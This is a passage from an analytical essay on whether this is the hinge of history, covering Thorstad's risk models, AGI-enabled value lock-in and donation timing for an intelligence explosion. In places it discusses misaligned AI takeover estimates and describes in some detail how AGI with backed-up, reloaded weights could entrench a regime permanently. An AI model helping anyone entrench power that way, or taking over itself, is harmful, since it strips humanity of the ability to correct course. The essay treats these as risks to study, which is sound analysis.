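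The second argument, which MacAskill considers the strongest for the hinge claim, is that the economy can't keep growing at near its present rate. World output grows by about 3.5 percent a year. If it grew by only 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would reach 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be a brief exception in a long history. It also brings new technologies quickly, so we are more likely to develop one that decides the future. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should think there is at least a 10 percent chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

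Both arguments distinguish the next few thousand years from the billions that may follow, but not this century from the next. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over 10,000 years comes to 0.1 percent per century. MacAskill adds that rapid change makes long-term projects harder to plan, so longtermists lose an advantage they would have in a stable world.

But 10,000 years is an upper limit on how long fast growth can last. MacAskill cites evidence that growth in the richest economies is slowing and that population trends could slow it further. He uses this to argue that we will stay on one planet for a long time, but slower growth would also end the period of fast growth sooner. If that period consists of the last 250 years and the next 250, the same 10 percent is spread over only five centuries, or 2 percent per century.

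### If the danger never passes

The Time of Perils view makes our era special only if the risk of extinction later falls. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Someone then cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing later risks. The expected value of the future before and after is

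before: *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

after: *v*(1 − *r* + *fr*)/*r*

The difference is *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving a 20 percent risk adds half a century's worth of value, and so does halving a 2 percent risk. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more extinction risk, but the expected future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel. On these assumptions, the same fractional cut adds the same value in any century.

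Ord developed this model, and found in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) that it makes the value of reducing existential risk "large, but not overwhelming". *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) quotes Ord's remark that there is "no sweet spot between these extremes" of high and low risk.

Thorstad relaxes the assumptions one at a time. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20 percent, but almost 50,000*v* when it is 0.2 percent. High risk now makes reducing it less valuable because a long future is less likely.

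The result changes if the danger passes. The table gives Thorstad's values for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, assuming a 20 percent risk in each dangerous century and a lower risk afterward.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

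Reducing existential risk now is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares facing a 20 percent daily chance of dying for just this weekend with facing it for a year. Someone in danger only this weekend should work hard to survive it, but someone in danger for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

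Even if the dangerous period is short, cutting risk in its first century isn't worth more than cutting it later in the period. With five dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, the cut is worth about 8*v* if made now. In the fifth century it would be worth about 20*v* to the people alive then, but humanity has only a 41 percent chance of getting that far, so its expected value today is again about 8*v*. This supports Parfit's claim about the next few centuries better than the claim about our own lifetimes. If money grows in the meantime, waiting would be better, unless the earliest cuts cost much less than later ones, as Shulman's crowding argument suggests.

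Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how this would reduce the risk so much or so quickly. Settling other planets would protect us mainly from natural disasters, and Ord puts the risk from those at only 1 in 10,000 this century, a tiny part of his estimate of the total risk. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will pay more for safety, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the danger comes from new technology, and that it assumes societies divide their resources optimally.

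In a later paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) partly answer the point about technology. They argue that if a risky technology already exists, further development can reduce the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making societies richer. They find that risk is typically lowest when the growth rate is above zero. This does not resolve Thorstad's doubt about whether real governments would pay for enough safety.

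Sittler gives a more general reason to expect risk to fall. If a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, account for most of the risk, humanity could hardly survive another thousand centuries without getting them under control. Surviving that long would therefore be strong evidence that the risk had fallen. But if technology keeps producing new dangers without end, surviving the old ones is much weaker evidence. Even a limited number of new dangers could make extinction very likely. If 500 new technologies each had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving them all.

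The best reply to Thorstad works even if we don't know which of these pictures is right. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some dangers come only once, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, and gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure our long-term survival. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that only two centuries are dangerous and the risk then falls to 0.01 percent per century. That alone would make the cut worth 16*v*, even if the risk stays at 20 percent forever in every other case. One possibility can dominate the result, as in Mogensen's averaging over population sizes.

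*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar reply to another of Thorstad's papers. It allows a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 percent chance that preventing one catastrophe lets us reach it before something else kills us. Together these chances cut the value of preventing the catastrophe by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10⁵² people. A commenter objected that the case for reducing risk then needs an extra assumption, that some technology could remove all the other risks, which many people and funders will not accept.

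The reply also depends on a 5 percent chance of lasting safety, which was described as a subjective judgment when a reader asked why it shouldn't be 0.5 or 50. At 0.5 percent, the contribution in the example falls from 16*v* to 0.8*v*, though it would rise again if the later risk were even lower. The reply is an argument for the value of reducing risk, not for the probability of the hinge claim. Someone who gives lasting safety a 10 percent chance may have good reason to spend money on preventing extinction now and still think that we probably don't live at the hinge of history.

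## Artificial intelligence, value lock-in and MacAskill's change of view

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers, MacAskill wrote that hardly anyone, past or future, can do as much as we can to make the future better. In his hinge chapter, published the same year, he predicted that the people to whom we could pass our resources will be more influential than we are. Both claims can be true if influence rises for a few more centuries and then falls for good, because the people of those centuries would still be a tiny share of everyone who ever lives. Parfit said something close to this. But much of the book's case rests on the idea that advanced AI could fix one set of values forever, which MacAskill had treated as doubtful in the chapter.

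### From early plasticity to permanent values

MacAskill compares civilization to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot. At some point it might cool and set in a beautiful or deformed shape, or it might shatter. He sees a similar pattern in the history of values and calls it "early plasticity, later rigidity". Crooked Timber's review *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this claim contentious, along with the claims that society is plastic now and that people can shape its future values.

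One of the book's examples comes from ancient China. In the centuries before unification, Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and Daoists competed for the support of rulers. The Qin dynasty, which unified the country in 221 BC, backed Legalism, and its minister Li Si persuaded the emperor to burn the books of rival schools. The dynasty fell within fifteen years. The Han emperors who followed turned to Confucianism, which remained the official doctrine for most of the next two thousand years.

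This is good evidence that values can persist for a long time, but not that they can become permanent. Li Si's attempt at lock-in failed almost at once, and Confucianism lost its official status in the early twentieth century. Rulers die, they can't control what their successors believe, and outsiders conquer them.

MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can, could remove these obstacles. Because an AGI is software, people could copy it exactly, keep backups and move it to new machines when the old ones wear out. They could build AGIs that share their goals, write the goals in directly, or perhaps upload their own minds. If one value system then dominated the world, no competitor would be left to dislodge it.

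In an endnote, MacAskill put the probability that misaligned AI takes over this century at about 3 percent, compared with Ord's figure of about 10 percent in *The Precipice*. MacAskill thought most of the risk came from scenarios involving a hot or cold war between great powers. Even so, 3 percent is higher than the 0.1 to 1 percent he had given in 2019 for this being the most influential century. If people could have prevented such a takeover, this century would almost certainly have been more influential than any later one. The 3 percent also excludes cases in which people use an obedient AGI to lock in their own values.

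### Could lock-in really last?

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century, had named lock-in as a weak point in his argument. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that he had no in-depth technical report to support it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) made the technical case in *AGI and lock-in*, arguing that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed statement of someone's values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Carl Shulman, the third author, had argued against MacAskill in 2019.

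MacAskill summarizes the method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It puts that AGI in charge of the country, or designs all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places so that no accident destroys them all. Because the enforcing AIs' goals could change as they keep learning, the government reloads the original AGI to check on them. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

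The last step matters most because it stops errors from accumulating. Each human generation learns its values from the one before, so small changes add up, but every reloaded copy starts from the same point. To judge anything in a world its makers never imagined, a copy would first have to learn about that world. It might go wrong while learning, but the next copy would not inherit the mistake.

All this requires people who can give an AGI exactly the goals they want, and a government whose rivals can't interfere. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson had already questioned whether AGI would bring either stable values or a takeover. He pointed out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change. Software is immortal too, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". He argued that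 immortality wouldn't produce a takeover either, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. He thought a single power could gain enough control only in Bostrom's scenario, where one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, and he doubted that would happen. He estimated that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

Reloading the original is a reasonable answer to the objection about drift, since no firm or nation has ever been able to consult an exact copy of its founders. Hanson's objection about takeover is harder to answer. MacAskill's 2025 essay describes several routes to lock-in. AI capabilities might grow so fast that a small lead becomes a decisive one. Rival countries could sign treaties that AGIs enforce. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them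 indefinitely. Neither the treaties nor the settlement of star systems requires a single ruler, which weakens Hanson's objection. But all these routes depend on guesses about politics and weapons after AGI, and MacAskill gave informal arguments of this kind little weight in his chapter.

Hanson also criticized the remedy MacAskill proposes in the book, a "long reflection" of perhaps centuries in which humanity avoids irreversible decisions and debates what a good society would be. Hanson argued that any central power strong enough to hold back competition for that long could impose its own values permanently. MacAskill recognizes part of this difficulty in what he calls the lock-in paradox, that we may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

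A regime could lock in its power without having the technology for permanent control at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, then uses those to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage is twice as long as the last, the regime needs only about 27 stages to reach a billion years. With a 95 percent chance of surviving each stage, it has about a one-in-four chance of getting there. If every stage lasted only ten years, it would have effectively no chance at the same odds per stage.

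MacAskill now expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, meaning that events before 2100 will determine much of how good the future will be. He attributes most of this fall to events other than human extinction or AI takeover. A third is an extraordinary share for one century if the future lasts a million of them. But it doesn't measure influence, because people may be unable to steer the events that matter. MacAskill thinks they can steer some of them, for instance by changing how countries divide up star systems.

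### "Wrong(ish)" about the hinge

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization in the effective altruism movement, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill about his earlier skepticism. MacAskill said he had changed his mind about AI timelines and now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He took even more seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities grow very rapidly once AI systems do AI research. The interviewers titled this part "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

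MacAskill begins his explanation by distinguishing two ways of forecasting. People who take the "outside view" start from base rates and expect long-run trends to continue, as he had done in the hinge post. People who take the "inside view" work out how something operates and what would follow, even if that would break the larger trend. Since writing the post, MacAskill had informally tracked which approach did better. He thought that certain inside-view forecasters in and around his community had consistently been right about COVID-19, the arrival of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. Some had also bet their own money and beaten the market by a wide margin.

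He also thought the evidence about AI had improved greatly. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability most important for an intelligence explosion, and researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. AI was also growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one. Investment can surge like this only once, so he expected unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years.

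MacAskill acknowledged that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of these views. He also wished he had tested the two approaches more formally. He listed successes but not failures, and the successes concern trends over a few years, so they provide little evidence about whether values could last a billion years.

The record of predictions bears on MacAskill's suspicion that people who believe the hinge claim have reasoned badly. If such people are often right, their arguments are less likely to be mistaken, and the Bayes factor goes up. The progress on research tests is simply new evidence. None of this answers Ord's point about priors, since a good record of predicting solar power doesn't show how to spread the probability of a decisive event over a vast future.

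How much this evidence should change someone's view depends on their prior. A few good forecasts are far from enough to overcome the prior in MacAskill's chapter, but modest evidence is enough for someone who starts from Ord's. This makes MacAskill's change of view much easier to justify, because he had already conceded in the 2019 discussion that our being early in history strongly supports the claim that we live at its hinge.

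I think the argument from investment adds the most. The older argument from economic growth could identify the next few centuries or millennia as decisive, but not this decade. Investment in AI can't keep multiplying for long, so if this surge produces AGI, the decisive period is probably close. If the surge ends without AGI, progress should slow and the argument would favor a later date.

More evidence of rapid progress has appeared since the interview. The evaluator METR measured software tasks by how long they take skilled people, and found that the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially, with a doubling time of several months.

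### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will drive at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill illustrated this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. In this scenario, the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who helped handle the real crisis, said the government would probably have acted more aggressively if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

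The danger comes from uneven speed. Mathematics and computer science could move very fast, while drug trials and large construction projects would still take time. Human judgment and institutions would hardly speed up. MacAskill expects governments to adopt AI advice more slowly than companies, because of privacy rules, procurement and worries about legitimacy. He thinks we could leave many of the resulting problems for an aligned superintelligence to solve, but not all of them, because some decisions will have to be made before it exists.

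The prospect of faster learning changes MacAskill's earlier argument from growing knowledge. If a century of learning takes a decade, a donor may need to wait only a few years.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

In his conversation with Tom Davidson on the Forethought podcast, MacAskill argued that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, not before it. Trammell had given nearly the opposite advice for the case where transformative AI is close.

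MacAskill thinks a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, because the market has not priced in the technology. He also expects the money to buy more. Charities now struggle to grow because they can't hire enough good people, and AI workers would remove that limit. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might find "crazy philanthropic bargains". They could direct AI researchers to biodefense, computer security and AI interpretability, or to neglected subjects such as population ethics. He thinks money could still be useful after AGI arrives.

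Carol N (2026) replied on behalf of Manifund, a charitable funding platform, in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's figure is 30 to 50 percent.

The reply's main argument is that other donors' money will grow just as fast. Many future donors already hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies, and have promised to give once they can sell. Suppose a donor's $1 billion would be half of all funding this year. If the donor waits until it has grown to $10 billion, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share would be about 1 percent. *we need unhobbled donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also urges individual donors to give before the new money arrives,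 though it predicts that the money will arrive slowly and unevenly.

Carol N assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of that year's funding, and the example treats both years as equally important. If the later year mattered 50 times as much, the two choices would be equally good. MacAskill could believe that the peak of an intelligence explosion matters that much more, but he would need a difference of roughly that size to justify waiting. The case for waiting depends on a donor's money growing faster than that of other donors with similar aims, and a tenfold return that they all share doesn't achieve that.

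The size of the return is also in dispute. A 10-fold gain in five years requires returns of 58 percent a year, and a 100-fold gain requires about 150 percent. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, generally assumes 5 percent after inflation. When a commenter suggested 50 to 100 percent a year, based on the record of some AI-focused funds, Dickens objected that other investors can see the same record, and that stocks that do very well for three to five years tend to lag afterward. The commenter also argued that if AI and related industries grow from about 3 percent of all capital to nearly all of it, owning them would return about 30-fold. But much of that growth would come from new investment, and today's shareholders wouldn't own all of it.

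Dickens's own model leaves out returns. Under it, a donor should give equal amounts each year until AI makes money irrelevant, averaging over the possible dates. If that date is equally likely to be five or ten years away, the donor should give 15 percent of the starting fund in each of the first five years and 5 percent in each of the next five. With a median of seven years and a wide spread, the donor should give about 20 percent at first, which is much closer to Manifund's position than to MacAskill's.

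Compound growth at ordinary rates made waiting very attractive over 200 years, but it hardly matters over four, when 5 percent a year adds only about a fifth. MacAskill's case now depends on beating the market, whereas Trammell's depended on other people's impatience. The old objection that a fund might drift from its purpose or be seized is also weaker, because at Trammell's rate of half a percent a year the chance of this over four years is only about 2 percent. MacAskill still worries about drift, and suggests that donors could irrevocably hand their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution.

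The argument from learning still holds if AI can do the learning. Carol N thinks that much of this learning takes calendar time, because new organizations have to find out what works and earn trust, and donors need practice before they can give away huge sums well. MacAskill shares some of this concern and worries that his whole argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on real-world experience that AI labor can't speed up. He also says that spending now to enable better giving later will often be the best option. Carol N replies that most ordinary donations already do this.

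They also disagree about how much money donors can spend well today. MacAskill estimates that perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year could go to opportunities worth funding now. Carol N points to US elections, with about $20 billion in spending in 2026 alone, because it matters a great deal who governs during an intelligence explosion. MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because the best current projects could use all the money they give.

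Waiting now carries a much more serious risk that there will be nothing left to influence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers", because by the time the money is ready, humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding. Carol N makes a similar point about control, arguing that waiting until AI is far more capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over.

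In a later comment, Carol N traced part of the disagreement to how much weight MacAskill gives to survival. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary so widely in value that aiming for the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. He also doubts that human extinction would leave our part of the universe empty. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, he gives better than even odds that another species would rebuild civilization if most other mammals survived, and about even odds that aliens would eventually arrive if no species on Earth did. If those civilizations were as good as ours on average, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75 percent less than it seems.

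But someone who cares mainly about which future we get also has a reason to hurry. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach lock-in escape velocity, so a group could begin entrenching its power before the intelligence explosion starts. Donors who had saved their money for the explosion would then be too late to stop that group.
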